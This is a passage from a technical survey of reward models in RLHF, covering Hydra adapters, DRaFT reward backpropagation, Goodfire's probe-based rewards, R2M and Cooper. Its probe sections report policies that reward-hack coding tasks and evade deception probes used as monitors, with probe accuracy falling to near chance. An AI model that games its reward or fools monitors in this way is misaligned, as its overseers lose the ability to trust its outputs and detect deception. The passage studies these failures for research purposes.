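Santacroce and colleagues also tested a joined version in which the policy and value model share one adapter. Both versions freeze the backbone, so the reward model is equally protected from changes during RLHF training. Comparing them shows what happens when the policy's and value model's losses update the same weights. This comparison is cleaner in one respect than OpenAI's 2020 ablation because both versions start from the same trained network.

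GPT-4 graded answers to 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives each method's average win rate against the other four, counting a tie as half a win. LoRA-PPO also uses adapters but keeps four full backbones.

| Method | Llama 7B: instructions | Llama 7B: assistant dialogues | Llama 7B: summaries | Llama 7B: StackExchange questions | Llama 7B: average | OPT 1.3B: average of two tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
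| Supervised model | 48.2 | 48.4 | 46.0 | 51.7 | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| LoRA-PPO | 48.8 | 49.0 | 55.5 | 49.4 | 50.7 | 56.6 |
| Jointly trained model, before PPO | 48.5 | 49.7 | 42.6 | 53.2 | 48.5 | 43.5 |
| Hydra, joined adapter | 50.4 | 52.1 | 43.1 | 40.4 | 46.5 | 47.5 |
| Hydra, separate adapters | 54.1 | 51.0 | 61.6 | 55.4 | 55.5 | 52.3 |

Separate adapters for the policy and value model did better on average than a single joint adapter at both model sizes, and on every task except assistant dialogues with Llama 7B. The joint version was highly unstable, and finding workable settings took several attempts. The researchers suspect that combining the policy and value model made PPO's usual instability worse, which is consistent with value and policy gradients interfering in a shared backbone. But a single adapter has half as many trainable weights, and the two versions used different learning rates,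 so interference may not explain the whole gap.

Hydra's lead over LoRA-PPO with Llama 7B is harder to interpret because the two methods started from different supervised models and used different reward models, and Hydra's reward model was often slightly better. The summarization scores are also doubtful. The paper's head-to-head results work out to about 55.9 for Hydra and 56.7 for LoRA-PPO, and GPT-4 preferred LoRA-PPO's summaries to Hydra's by 42.6% to 36.8%. Hydra would still lead on average with those figures. With OPT 1.3B, LoRA-PPO led.

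Fixing the reward weights did not prevent over-optimisation. On StackExchange questions, LoRA-PPO's reward model scored the trained policy's answer above the supervised model's in 89.8% of comparisons, while GPT-4's ratings slightly favoured the supervised model. Hydra's reward model scored its trained policy's answer higher in 89% of comparisons, but GPT-4 rated the answers about equal to those from before PPO. LoRA-PPO and the joined version of Hydra also learned to repeat text on this dataset, but Hydra with separate adapters did not.

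The savings in memory and time are clearer. Santacroce and colleagues measured them using Llama 7B and 800-token sequences on eight 80 GB GPUs.

| Method | Batch size per GPU | Memory for models (GB per GPU) | Total memory (GB per GPU) | Generation and scoring (seconds per answer) | Updates (seconds per answer) | Total (seconds per answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-PPO | 1 | 53.2 | 68.0 | 17.23 | 1.52 | 18.75 |
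| Hydra, joined adapter | 4 | 14.3 | 67.9 | 4.63 | 0.38 | 5.01 |
| Hydra, separate adapters | 4 | 15.9 | 71.1 | 4.88 | 1.59 | 6.47 |

The 15.9 gigabytes are less than the 24 calculated above because the training software splits Adam's running averages across the GPUs. Hydra used the memory it saved to process four answers at once, which cut the time per answer by 65%. Almost all of that came from faster generation, since updates took about as long as before. The second adapter took only 1.6 gigabytes, which was worth it for the better average results. At 1,024 tokens the joined version was also no longer faster, because generation took up most of the time.

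Hydra saves less memory if the alternative is a reward model much smaller than the policy, as with the largest InstructGPT model. It also ties the reward model to the policy's starting point. Hydra trains the reward model together with the language head on the same backbone, so retraining the reward model this way also changes the reference model.

### Adapters in current training libraries

Hydra's experiments used models from 2022 and 2023 and did not include PPO that trained all the weights, which was too expensive to run. Later work suggests that using adapters need not reduce quality much. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* cites a 2025 finding from Thinking Machines Lab that well-configured LoRA can match full fine-tuning with about 67% of the compute. verl's February 2026 guide reports almost the same speed and final performance as full training for a 0.5-billion-parameter model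 at rank 32 and a 32-billion-parameter model at rank 128, but warns that very low ranks can hurt convergence. It also gives settings for training a 72-billion-parameter policy on eight 80-gigabyte GPUs. At 16 bytes per parameter, full training would need about 1,150 gigabytes for that policy alone, which is more than the GPUs' combined 640 gigabytes.

Several libraries now recover the reference model by switching adapters off. PyTorch's *disable_adapter* does this for a block of code and switches the adapters back on afterwards. In verl-omni's *Config Explanation*, the setting "reference" means no adapter is active.

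AgileRL's *LLM Proximal Policy Optimization (LLM PPO)* describes a design closer to Hydra, with separate policy and critic adapters on a frozen backbone. A function for temporarily selecting another adapter restores the policy's adapter when it finishes, which prevents later code from using the critic's by mistake. The library can also train the critic alone for the first few steps. But its examples compute rewards with a function that checks answers, so they have no reward head to keep separate.

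Hugging Face's TRL library runs the reward model on the shared backbone but stores its learned weights in a separate adapter. As Hugging Face's *PEFT Integration* explains, developers first train a reward adapter, then load it alongside a new adapter for PPO. Switching off all the adapters gives the reference model but not the reward model. The program must switch on the reward adapter to score an answer, and must exclude that adapter from the optimiser. Because the reward adapter is separate, developers can replace the reward model without changing the backbone, and supervised training doesn't need pairs of answers. The example attaches a value head to the policy, so the policy and value model share an adapter, as in Hydra's weaker joined version. Hugging Face calls the feature experimental and says that it has not extensively tested whether training converges.

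The list of trainers in Hugging Face's *TRL* also marks PPO, but not GRPO, as experimental. When GRPO uses a program as its verifier, the only models left are the policy and the reference model, and one backbone with one adapter can serve as both.

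## Image generators trained by gradients through a frozen reward model

In Hydra-RLHF, as in most RLHF, the policy learns from the reward model's scores alone. Developers of image generators can also use the reward model's gradients. They freeze its weights but keep the score in the computation graph, so gradients flow from the score through the reward model into the generator. Researchers call this direct reward backpropagation. The optimiser updates only the generator, so training can't raise the scores by changing the reward model, as it did in the worked example.

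### Why this suits images better than text

A diffusion model turns random noise into a picture by removing some of the noise at each of, say, 50 steps. Every step is arithmetic on continuous numbers, and the program can draw the starting noise in advance and treat it as a constant, so gradients can pass from the reward model's score back to the diffusion model's weights.

In a language model, sampling tokens breaks the gradient path from the reward model to the policy. Gumbel-Softmax avoids this by replacing the chosen token with a smooth blend of tokens. *RRPO* (2025) describes a speech-synthesis method that uses this technique. For text, the reward model would have to score blends of words that nobody wrote or compared, and it would need the same token list as the policy.

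### How DRaFT works

The main early example is DRaFT, or direct reward fine-tuning, from Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023), in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. They trained LoRA adapters on the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their scorers included HPSv2, which predicts which images people prefer, and a predictor that rates an image's beauty from 1 to 10. For a finished image $x_0$ and a prompt $c$, the chain rule gives

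$$\nabla_\theta\, r_\psi(x_0,c) = \left(\frac{\partial x_0}{\partial \theta}\right)^{\top} \nabla_{x_0} r_\psi(x_0,c)$$

where $\theta$ is the generator's trainable weights and $\psi$ the reward model's frozen ones. The last factor holds the slope of the score for every pixel value, and a 512-by-512 colour image has 786,432 of them. The other factor describes how each pixel value depends on each weight. Backpropagation multiplies the two together one generation step at a time, starting from the last.

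Backpropagating through all 50 sampling steps takes a lot of memory. DRaFT reduces this by storing only each step's input and recomputing the rest during the backward pass. A variant, DRaFT-$K$, detaches the partly finished image $K$ steps before the end, so gradients reach the weights only through the last $K$ steps. Clark and colleagues found that this also gave better results than backpropagating through every step.

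| Method | Average HPSv2 score |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, before training | 0.270 |
| DRaFT, all 50 steps | 0.303 |
| DRaFT, last 30 steps | 0.312 |
| DRaFT, last 10 steps | 0.343 |
| DRaFT, last 5 steps | 0.350 |
| DRaFT, last step | 0.347 |
| DRaFT-LV | 0.354 |
| ReFL | 0.343 |

The likely reason is that gradients grow as they pass back through the steps. If each step enlarged the gradient by 10%, 50 steps would multiply it by about 117. Clipping the gradients helped the 50-step version but did not close the gap. The one-step gradient ignores the weights' effect on earlier steps and is nearly at right angles to the gradient through more than 30 steps. It still works, probably because the generator uses the same weights at every step. When Clark and colleagues switched the trained adapter on for only part of the process, it needed at least 10 to 20 steps to change the images much.

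DRaFT-LV, the low-variance version, adds fresh noise to the finished image twice, removes it each time with the generator, and combines the two reward gradients. It learned about twice as fast as the one-step version and used about 10% more computation.

ReFL, a related method from *ImageReward* (2023), stops denoising at a random late step, predicts the finished image in one jump and backpropagates the reward model's score for that prediction. AlignProp, another related method, from *Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Reward Backpropagation* (2023), backpropagates through a random number of denoising steps, because backpropagating through all of them made the generator produce the same image for every prompt within two epochs.

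Clark and colleagues also tried a critic built like Hydra's, from the frozen reward model plus a trainable adapter. It predicted the final score from unfinished images, and the generator was trained on the critic's gradients. This method beat 50-step DRaFT but not the truncated versions, perhaps because the critic predicted poorly at early, noisy steps.

On 45 animal prompts, DRaFT raised the beauty score more than 200 times faster than DDPO, a reinforcement learning method that uses only sampled scores. DDPO needed 50,000 scored images to reach a score of 7.4. These results are dated because they come from a 2022 image generator and an early reinforcement learning method. They also measure how fast the score rose, not how fast the images improved.

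### Over-optimisation and the remedies tried

The images improved at first, but with more training on the beauty score, the generator ended up producing very similar high-scoring pictures. Training on HPSv2 made images more colourful but less like photographs. Generators trained on preferences sometimes drew elaborate pictures when the prompt asked for a simple drawing.

Clark and colleagues tried to restore variety by randomly switching off units in the beauty predictor during training, but the images became alike even with 95% of units switched off. A bonus for differences between images in the same batch increased variety, but it lowered the beauty score and could make the images overly stylised.

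They also compared three ways to limit over-optimisation of HPSv2: adding a KL penalty, stopping training early, and scaling down the adapter's output after training. Multiplying the output by 0.75, for example, keeps only part of the change made by training. Scaling down worked best when they scored the images with PickScore, a preference model they had not used in training. However, this test is weakened by the fact that HPSv2 and PickScore are both fine-tuned from OpenCLIP-H, so they may share some errors.

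### Why gradients can exploit errors that sampled scores miss

An adversarial example is an image with changes that are too small for a person to notice but make a classifier give the wrong label. Attackers usually find these changes by following the classifier's gradient. Suppose an image has $d$ pixel values, the score's slope with respect to each value has size $g$, and the attacker changes every value by a small amount $\epsilon$. If every change goes in the direction that raises the score, the total gain is $\epsilon g d$. If the directions are random, the score typically moves by only about $\epsilon g \sqrt{d}$. For 786,432 values, the gain from the chosen directions is about 887 times larger.

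Direct reward backpropagation applies the same kind of gradient to the generator's weights. The generator can't adjust each pixel freely, so when it exploits the reward model's errors, the effects tend to be visible. Clark and colleagues showed this by training generators to draw other animals, such as mice, that a classifier would label as cats. The animals mostly kept their shapes but acquired cat-like textures.

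A one-dimensional example shows how a gradient can follow an error that sampled scores would average away. Let $x$ be some property of the image, such as its brightness, and suppose that people prefer lower values. The reward model has learned this preference but also has a small ripple:

$$r(x) = -0.5x + 0.02\sin(50x), \qquad r'(x) = -0.5 + \cos(50x)$$

The ripple never changes the score by more than 0.02, but it is steep. At $x=0$ the score's slope is $+0.5$, so the reward gradient pushes $x$ up, which is the wrong direction. Training would settle near $x = 0.021$, where the score is 0.007 higher than at $x=0$ and the true quality is 0.010 lower. The loss is tiny, but a real image has many such properties, and the errors can add up.

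Suppose the program compares the scores at $x=0.1$ and $x=-0.1$, which are $-0.069$ and $+0.069$. Training then moves $x$ down, as people would want. If random trials are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ripple's average slope is $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004.

The protection comes from the spread of the trials, so averaging reward gradients over the same spread would work equally well. It does not protect against broad errors. If a reward model prefers oversaturated colours across the whole range of images, training on sampled scores also leads to oversaturation, but more slowly.

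### The case for reward gradients

The speed that helps a generator exploit errors also helps it learn what the reward model gets right. Suppose the score is a linear function of $d$ output values, and a program estimates its gradient $g$ by adding normally distributed noise to the output and looking at the scores. Even with a perfect baseline, the estimate $\hat g$ from $n$ samples has a relative error of

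$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - g\rVert^2}{\lVert g\rVert^2} = \frac{d+1}{n}$$

Estimating the gradient to within about 10% takes 200 samples for one output value and about 100,000 for 1,000 values. Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly from one image. Its advantage is smaller in a real generator, because the score is not linear and the outputs do not vary independently.

Clark and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning discards useful information when the reward is differentiable. They also see some value in rapid over-optimisation, because developers can soon see where a reward model needs fixing. Reinforcement learning, however, needs only sampled scores, so it works with any reward, including a program that counts objects or checks spelling.

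### Successors from 2025 and 2026

Both approaches remain in use, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers them. Many recent generators use flow matching, which is closely related to diffusion and trains the network to predict the direction from noise towards the image.

*Z-Reward* (2026) extends ReFL to earlier steps and combines scores for realism, beauty, physical plausibility and fit to the prompt. *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the memory use and growing gradients that led DRaFT to truncate backpropagation. Its method, FlowBP, generates the image without recording gradients, saves the result of every step, then recomputes a few chosen steps with gradients on. It detaches the inputs to most of those steps, so a gradient passes back through at most one other step. FlowBP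 beat earlier gradient methods on most measures across three generators.

*Directly Aligning the Full Diffusion Trajectory with Fine-Grained Human Preference* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces SRPO, which targets over-optimisation more directly. The first of SRPO's two parts, Direct-Align, adds known noise to a finished image. Because this noise is known, Direct-Align can subtract most of it exactly and leave only a small part for the generator to predict, which makes training on early steps possible. When annotators compared versions trained on different steps, the one trained only on the last quarter of the noise levels clearly produced the most over-processed images. So the truncation that gave DRaFT its high scores may also have encouraged over-optimisation.

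The second part changes the reward. Scorers such as HPSv2 multiply an encoding of the image, $f(x)$, by an encoding of the text. SRPO scores each image against two versions of the prompt, one with a desired quality added and one with an unwanted quality:

$$r(x) = f(x)^\top C_1 - f(x)^\top C_2 = f(x)^\top (C_1 - C_2)$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two text encodings. If glossy skin adds 0.02 to both scores, the subtraction removes that bonus.

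*Flow-GRPO* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes the sampling approach, adapting GRPO to flow matching. A flow-matching generator normally follows a fixed path from its starting noise, so Flow-GRPO adds randomness at each step while preserving the overall distribution of images. Each step then has a probability that GRPO can raise or lower, as it does with tokens. Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval, a test of object counts, colours and positions, from 63% to 95%.

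Flow-GRPO can also over-optimise. GenEval training reached the same 95% without a KL penalty, but an automatic image-quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77, compared with 4.01 with the penalty. When Liu and colleagues trained on PickScore without the penalty, quality held up, but different starting noise produced nearly identical images. The penalty prevented this but lengthened training. They report very little reward hacking with the penalty. However, *GDRO* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports severe hacking in Flow-GRPO, including giant lettering and almost flat drawings.

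### Reward gradients and sampled scores compared

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, cite an earlier hypothesis that reward gradients make over-optimisation more likely. Their own experiments used reinforcement learning and produced distorted objects and duplicated limbs with every reward they tried. The scorers were part of the problem. When HPS was tested on pairs of images with and without such faults, it scored the faultless image higher only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. *GRPO-Guard* (2025), which repairs the clipping in GRPO for image generators, also acknowledges that its fix can't remove errors in the reward model.

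The SRPO paper has the closest like-for-like test. Shen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with both approaches, using the same reward model, HPSv2.1. DanceGRPO, like Flow-GRPO, learns from sampled scores. The human ratings are the percentage of images that annotators rated excellent.

| Method | Reward signal | HPSv2.1 score | GenEval | Excellent: realism | Excellent: overall | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
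| FLUX.1-dev, before training | None | 0.289 | 0.678 | 8.2 | 5.3 | – |
| ReFL | Gradient | 0.298 | 0.656 | 5.5 | 3.1 | 16 |
| DRaFT-LV | Gradient | 0.296 | 0.636 | 8.3 | 4.7 | 24 |
| DanceGRPO | Sampled score | 0.297 | 0.585 | 5.3 | 3.7 | 480 |
| Direct-Align alone | Gradient | 0.294 | 0.668 | 5.9 | 3.9 | 16 |
| SRPO | Gradient, relative reward | 0.289 | 0.665 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 5.3 |

ReFL, DRaFT-LV and DanceGRPO reached almost the same reward, and people liked the images from all three less than the original generator's. DanceGRPO's overall rating was between those of ReFL and DRaFT-LV, the two methods that use reward gradients, and its GenEval score for following prompts fell furthest. So this test gives no evidence that reward gradients do more damage for a given rise in reward. The two gradient methods did reach that reward with 20 to 30 times less computing time, so a developer has less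 time to notice the damage and stop.

Direct-Align alone also scored below the original generator, so training on early steps was not enough to improve it. Most of SRPO's improvement seems to come from the relative reward, and SRPO's ordinary HPSv2.1 score did not rise. In this experiment, changing what the reward measured mattered far more than choosing between gradients and sampled scores.

The evidence is limited because Shen and colleagues were promoting their own method and wrote their own versions of ReFL and DRaFT-LV. The table also gives only one result per method, so it can't show how quality changes as the reward rises. *Explore or Converge?* (2026) has a better design for that purpose. It trains every method until its beauty score nears 6.0, compares other measures, and then repeats the comparison at different reward levels. A similar test of reward gradients against sampled scores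 would also need to measure variety, which DRaFT lost and the table doesn't measure.

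## Goodfire's reward probes: scoring with a frozen copy of the model

Unlike a reward model for images, which takes a finished picture as input, a probe takes a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute while processing text. It uses them to estimate whether some property is present, such as a false claim. The simplest probes are linear. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a network with three neurons, whose activations average 0.8, 0 and 0.35 when it processes text about cats. To score new activations of, say, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, a probe can multiply each one by the matching average and add the results, which gives 0.62.

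Developers mostly use probes to monitor models. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) also train models against probes, because a probe can reward a good internal process as well as a good output. They warn that a monitor may stop being reliable once models are trained against it.

### A scorer whose backbone is the policy

Freezing a probe's few weights is easy, but it does not keep the score for a given text constant, because the layers that feed the probe belong to the policy and change during training. If training raises the first activation from 0.6 to 0.9, the score for the same text rises from 0.62 to 0.86. In effect, the policy is the reward model's backbone, as in the shared network that OpenAI gave up on in 2019.

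If the score is still attached to the computation graph, its gradient points towards such changes. For a linear probe, the gradient with respect to the activations is the probe's weights, so the optimiser can raise the score by shifting the activations in that direction without changing a word of the answer. Image generators trained through a frozen reward model don't have this problem, because the score can rise only if the picture changes.

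### How Goodfire built the reward

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, used probes to train Google's open model Gemma 3 12B to make fewer false claims in long answers. They call their method reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR). A larger model with web search could have checked the policy's work during training, but they estimate this would have cost about $344,000 over 300 steps. Computing the rewards with probes cost about $3,800.

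The probes were trained on labels from the same kind of checker. Gemma answered about 21,000 factual questions four times each, and Gemini 2.5 Pro found almost 5 million checkable claims in the answers. Gemini then searched the web and marked 23% of the claims as unsupported. Gemma had to maintain, correct or retract each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded the corrections and retractions. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the mistake, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right claim.

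| Probe | What it predicts | Gemma layers it reads | Use in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | Whether a token belongs to the same claim as the token before it | 20 | Finds claims |
| Classification | Whether a claim is unsupported | 20 and 30 | Selects claims for the policy to revisit |
| Correction | Which of five grades Gemini would give a correction | 20 | Reward |
| Retraction | Which of three grades Gemini would give a retraction | 20 and 30 | Reward |

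All four probes are small attention networks, more flexible than a linear probe but far smaller than an ordinary reward model. On held-out data, the classification probe had an AUC of 0.94, meaning it scored a random unsupported claim higher than a random supported one 94% of the time.

During reinforcement learning, the policy writes long answers and the program runs them through a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The first two probes read the copy's activations and flag claims with an estimated 70% or higher chance of being unsupported. The policy then writes 32 responses to each selected claim, and the frozen copy processes those too. If $p$ is the relevant probe's probability that a response succeeded, the basic rewards are

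$$r_{\text{correct}} = \text{clip}(p,\,0.1,\,0.95), \qquad r_{\text{retract}} = 0.65\;\text{clip}(p-\lambda,\,0.1,\,0.95)$$

Retractions are easier to get right than corrections, so they receive a smaller reward. The program raises $\lambda$ whenever retractions make up more than 40% of the responses. With $p=0.8$ and $\lambda=0.1$, a correction receives 0.8 and a retraction about 0.46. The frozen Gemma also generates a written assessment of each response's form. An unreadable response receives −0.2 and a vague one receives 0, regardless of the probe's output.

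### What the frozen copy adds

Prasad and colleagues froze the scoring model so that the policy would not learn to evade the probes. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the project, explains that gradients cannot flow through probes that run on a frozen copy. Detaching the score would also block those gradients, even if the probes ran on the policy's live activations. Unlike detaching, using a frozen copy ensures that the same text always produces the same activations and therefore the same score. The formula for a reward that shares weights with the policy had a second term, the average of $\nabla_\theta r_\theta$. Detaching a live probe leaves that term out of the calculation, whereas with a frozen copy the term is actually zero.

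The scorer is then an ordinary frozen reward model with an unusually small trained part. It could share its backbone with the reference model used for the KL penalty, but Prasad and colleagues replace their reference model with the current policy every 192 steps. The probes need the original weights, so after the first replacement the program has to keep both those weights and the new reference model.

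The frozen copy's activations reflect how the original model represents the text, but they contain no information about how the policy came to write it. This limitation matters little for hallucinations, since a claim is true or false however the policy produced it. It matters more when developers want to reward the way a model reaches its answer. Booth reports in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Goodfire announced a technique with this aim in November 2026, and that it has so far been tested only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

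### Results and checks for evasion

The complete system cut hallucinations by 58% on held-out questions, but reinforcement learning explains only part of this. The trained policy alone hallucinated 10% less than the original model. Inserting corrections and retractions while the policy was still writing an answer made the rest of the answer more accurate, which added 35 percentage points to the reduction. The other 13 points came from the claims that the corrections and retractions fixed. The system also wrote 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to choose one. Goodfire reports that inserting the untrained model's responses to flagged claims already reduced hallucinations in the rest of the answer by 24.9%.

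Prasad and colleagues checked whether the policy had learned to satisfy the probes without becoming more accurate. Gemini graded the policy's corrections and retractions independently of the probes, and graded them higher as training went on. The trained policy made almost as many checkable claims per answer as the original (63.4 against 63.6), so it had not simply become evasive. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained policy's answer 50.9% of the time.

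Goodfire also ran the reward probes on the trained policy's own activations. The probes picked out responses about as well as on the frozen copy's, so the policy's internal representations had apparently not drifted far. A developer can therefore drop the copy after training, which saves about 24 gigabytes of memory for a model of this size in a 16-bit format.

The evidence has gaps. Gemini supplied both the probes' training labels and the final grades, so any systematic mistakes could appear in both, although the researchers audited labels by hand. The test on the policy's own activations used a single seed. The main comparisons don't include a policy rewarded on its live activations, so they can't show that the frozen copy was necessary. Training lasted 360 steps, and Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that the policy might learn to evade the probes with further optimisation.

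Not every informative feature makes a useful reward. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts* describes a robot-control model whose internal features were associated with success in a small pilot. Choosing actions using a reward built from those features raised the reward considerably but did not make the robot succeed more often.

### Four ways to use a probe in training

| Arrangement | Gradients flow from the score into the policy's activations | The same text can get a different score later | The policy is rewarded for text that scores well | New data changes the probe's weights |
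|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe in the differentiable loss | Yes | Yes | Only if the score is also used as a reward | No |
| Detached probe on live activations | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Detached probe on a frozen copy | No | No | Yes | No |
| Detached probe on live activations, retrained during the run | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A live probe can become inaccurate even if nobody uses it as a reward. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a literature review on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an example from *The Obfuscation Atlas*, a study by Taufeeque and colleagues. They trained models on coding problems where cheating could earn the reward. The AUC of general-purpose deception probes fell from about 0.99 to between 0.38 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The models also became more likely to describe this kind of cheating as acceptable, which suggests they no longer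 represented it as deception.

Retraining a probe can correct for this, but only with suitable data. The general-purpose probes did badly whether the researchers trained them before or after reinforcement learning, while a new probe trained on the coding task separated cheating from honest solutions perfectly. But Taufeeque and colleagues found that retraining probes during the run made little difference to how often training produced an honest policy. Retraining also lets the policy's answers influence the next probe, as they do with an ordinary reward model.

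### Whether detaching removes the pressure

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that policy-gradient training puts no direct pressure on activations to fool a detached probe. The probe's score only multiplies the gradient of $\log\pi_\theta$. To see what this rules out, take a change to the weights, in direction $v$, that alters the activations but not the probability of any answer. In a simple network, doubling the weights that produce an activation and halving those that read it has this effect. Since $v\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=0$ for every answer,

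$$v\cdot\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=0$$

and the policy gradient has no component in that direction, however much the change would raise the score. With an attached probe, the extra term $\mathbb{E}[v\cdot\nabla_\theta r_\theta]$ generally isn't zero.

Critics reply that reinforcement learning was designed to raise rewards that can't be differentiated, and that it does so successfully. If an undesirable answer happens to score well, training makes both that answer and the internal computation that produces it more likely. The critics also think the published runs are too short to show that detached probes are safe.

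With RLFR's settings, even rare probe errors matter. If a probe wrongly approved one response in 10,000, each update of 32,768 responses would include about three such errors, for a total of nearly 1,200 over 360 updates. If one of them scored 0.95 and the other 31 responses in its group scored 0.1, its advantage before rescaling would be 0.82, compared with −0.03 for each of the others.

Taufeeque and colleagues accept that this indirect pressure exists, but they claim it acts through the text, where developers can limit it. With a strong enough KL penalty and a large enough penalty from the probe, all four models they tested learned honest policies. These policies passed the coding tests as often as policies trained with no incentive to cheat. Adding the probe to the reward also caused no more drift in the activations than ordinary reinforcement learning did.

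In other experiments, policies have learned to evade the detectors used to reward them. The LessWrong review suggests that whether this happens depends on how easily training can find an honest policy that earns a high reward. In RLFR that should be fairly easy, because a model that doesn't know the right answer can retract its claim.

Detaching a live probe removes the gradient that would push the policy towards activations that score better with the same text. As critics point out, the policy still learns to write whatever scores well, and its activations may change as it does so. Scoring with a frozen copy of the model prevents those changes from affecting the score, but the policy is still trained towards text that scores well. To check for evasion, developers can keep some probes out of training, ideally ones trained on different data and layers.

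### A reward model that reads the policy's current state

Goodfire treats changes in the policy's activations as a threat to the scorer, but *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) makes use of them. Its system, R2M, feeds the policy's last-layer activations, or hidden states, into a separate reward model so that the reward model can adapt as the policy's writing changes.

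The reward model first reads the prompt and answer in the usual way and produces a summary $H$. An added attention layer then uses $H$ to pick out information from the policy's hidden states, producing a second summary $\hat H$. The scoring head receives a mixture:

$$H_{\text{final}} = (1-\omega_t)\,\hat H + \omega_t H, \qquad \omega_t = \max\left(\tfrac12\cos\tfrac{\pi t}{T}+\tfrac12,\ \Omega\right)$$

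where $t$ is the current training round, $T$ the total number of rounds and $\Omega$ a minimum weight for the original summary. The hidden states have no influence at the start, and halfway through they count as much as the original summary if $\Omega$ is no higher than 0.5.

R2M trains the policy and the reward model in separate phases. It saves the policy's hidden states while the policy writes, and the score affects the policy only through the advantage. During the last policy update on each batch, R2M saves fresh hidden states, then uses them to train the reward model's attention layer and scoring head while the backbone stays frozen. A working implementation presumably detaches the saved states, because PyTorch normally discards their graph after the policy's backward pass, and sending gradients back through it would cause an error. Even without gradients between the two models, the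 same text can get a new score if the policy or the scoring layers change.

R2M needs no new labels because it treats the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in each group as the preferred and rejected ones. This could reinforce the reward model's existing mistakes, but in the Llama 3 8B experiment, accuracy on held-out preference data rose from 72.3% for the original reward model to 78.6% for R2M. The table gives the Llama 3 8B policy's length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2. All the trained policies used RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average of the others in its group.

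| Reward model used to train the policy | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 22.9 |
| Ordinary frozen reward model | 28.4 |
| Hidden states added, new layers never trained | 24.4 |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4 |
| Scoring head retrained, no hidden states | 31.0 |
| R2M | 34.5 |

The hidden states clearly help once the new layers have learned to use them, but the experiment doesn't show that those states need to come from the current policy. Reading them from a frozen copy of the policy would have tested this, and would have kept the policy's changing activations out of the score. The paper's theoretical argument doesn't settle the question either, because although it gives a smaller upper bound on error for R2M than for an ordinary reward model, both bounds contain the same term for the change in the policy's answers, which is the problem R2M is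 meant to address.

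## Retraining the reward model while the policy learns: Cooper and foresighted policy optimisation

R2M keeps training part of its reward model while the policy learns, whereas most RLHF systems freeze the reward model. A frozen reward model can go out of date because it learned from comparisons of one policy's answers, and training then moves the policy towards answers that nobody has compared.

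Suppose the original answers ran from 50 to 150 words, people preferred the longer ones, and the reward model learned to add 0.01 to the score for every word. That rule works well enough within the original range. But a policy trained against it may start writing 600-word answers, which earn 6 points for length even though no labeller has read an answer that long. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe this problem, known as distribution shift, as an important disadvantage of collecting preferences only once. The usual remedy is to have people compare the new answers and then retrain the reward model.

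Wolf and colleagues simulated four rounds of this cycle with small models. The policy had 410 million parameters, the reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a fixed 7-billion-parameter reward model replaced the human labellers. In each round, this larger model compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts. Over-optimisation tended to shrink from round to round, but most methods improved little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

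Pooling the comparisons from every round worked much better than the other ways of combining the data. The reward model started from the same checkpoint each round, as in OpenAI's 2019 system. Restarting the policy from its supervised checkpoint was reliable, while policies that carried over earlier training often failed to recover from early over-optimisation.

### How Cooper updates both models

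*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) updates the reward model at every training step instead of between rounds. Its policy solves maths problems with known answers, so a program could supply the reward directly, but such programs reject many correct solutions. In a labelled set containing 549 correct solutions, the checking program Math-Verify accepted 345 of them, along with 15 incorrect ones. It rejected the other 204 correct solutions, typically because it could not extract an answer from an unusual format.

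Cooper therefore scores the policy's answers with a reward model and uses Math-Verify only to pick that model's training examples. The reward model, VerifyRM, has 1.5 billion parameters and reads the question, the known answer and the policy's answer. Its initial training used about 58,700 solutions whose correctness Math-Verify and a language-model judge agreed on. On the maths part of VerifyBench, a test of answer checkers, VerifyRM was 89.4% accurate, compared with 79.9% for Math-Verify.

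For each question, a training step works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 answers. VerifyRM scores them, and the program turns the scores into GRPO advantages.
2. The program picks a positive example at random from the answers that Math-Verify accepts.
3. An assistant language model rewrites that answer so that it reaches a wrong result, which gives a negative example. If Math-Verify accepts the rewritten answer, the assistant tries again.
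4. The program updates the policy with the GRPO loss, then updates VerifyRM with a pairwise loss.

The pairwise loss is the usual one for reward models, with the positive example as the preferred answer and the negative example as the rejected one. If the program can't build a valid pair for a question, it skips that question's reward-model update.

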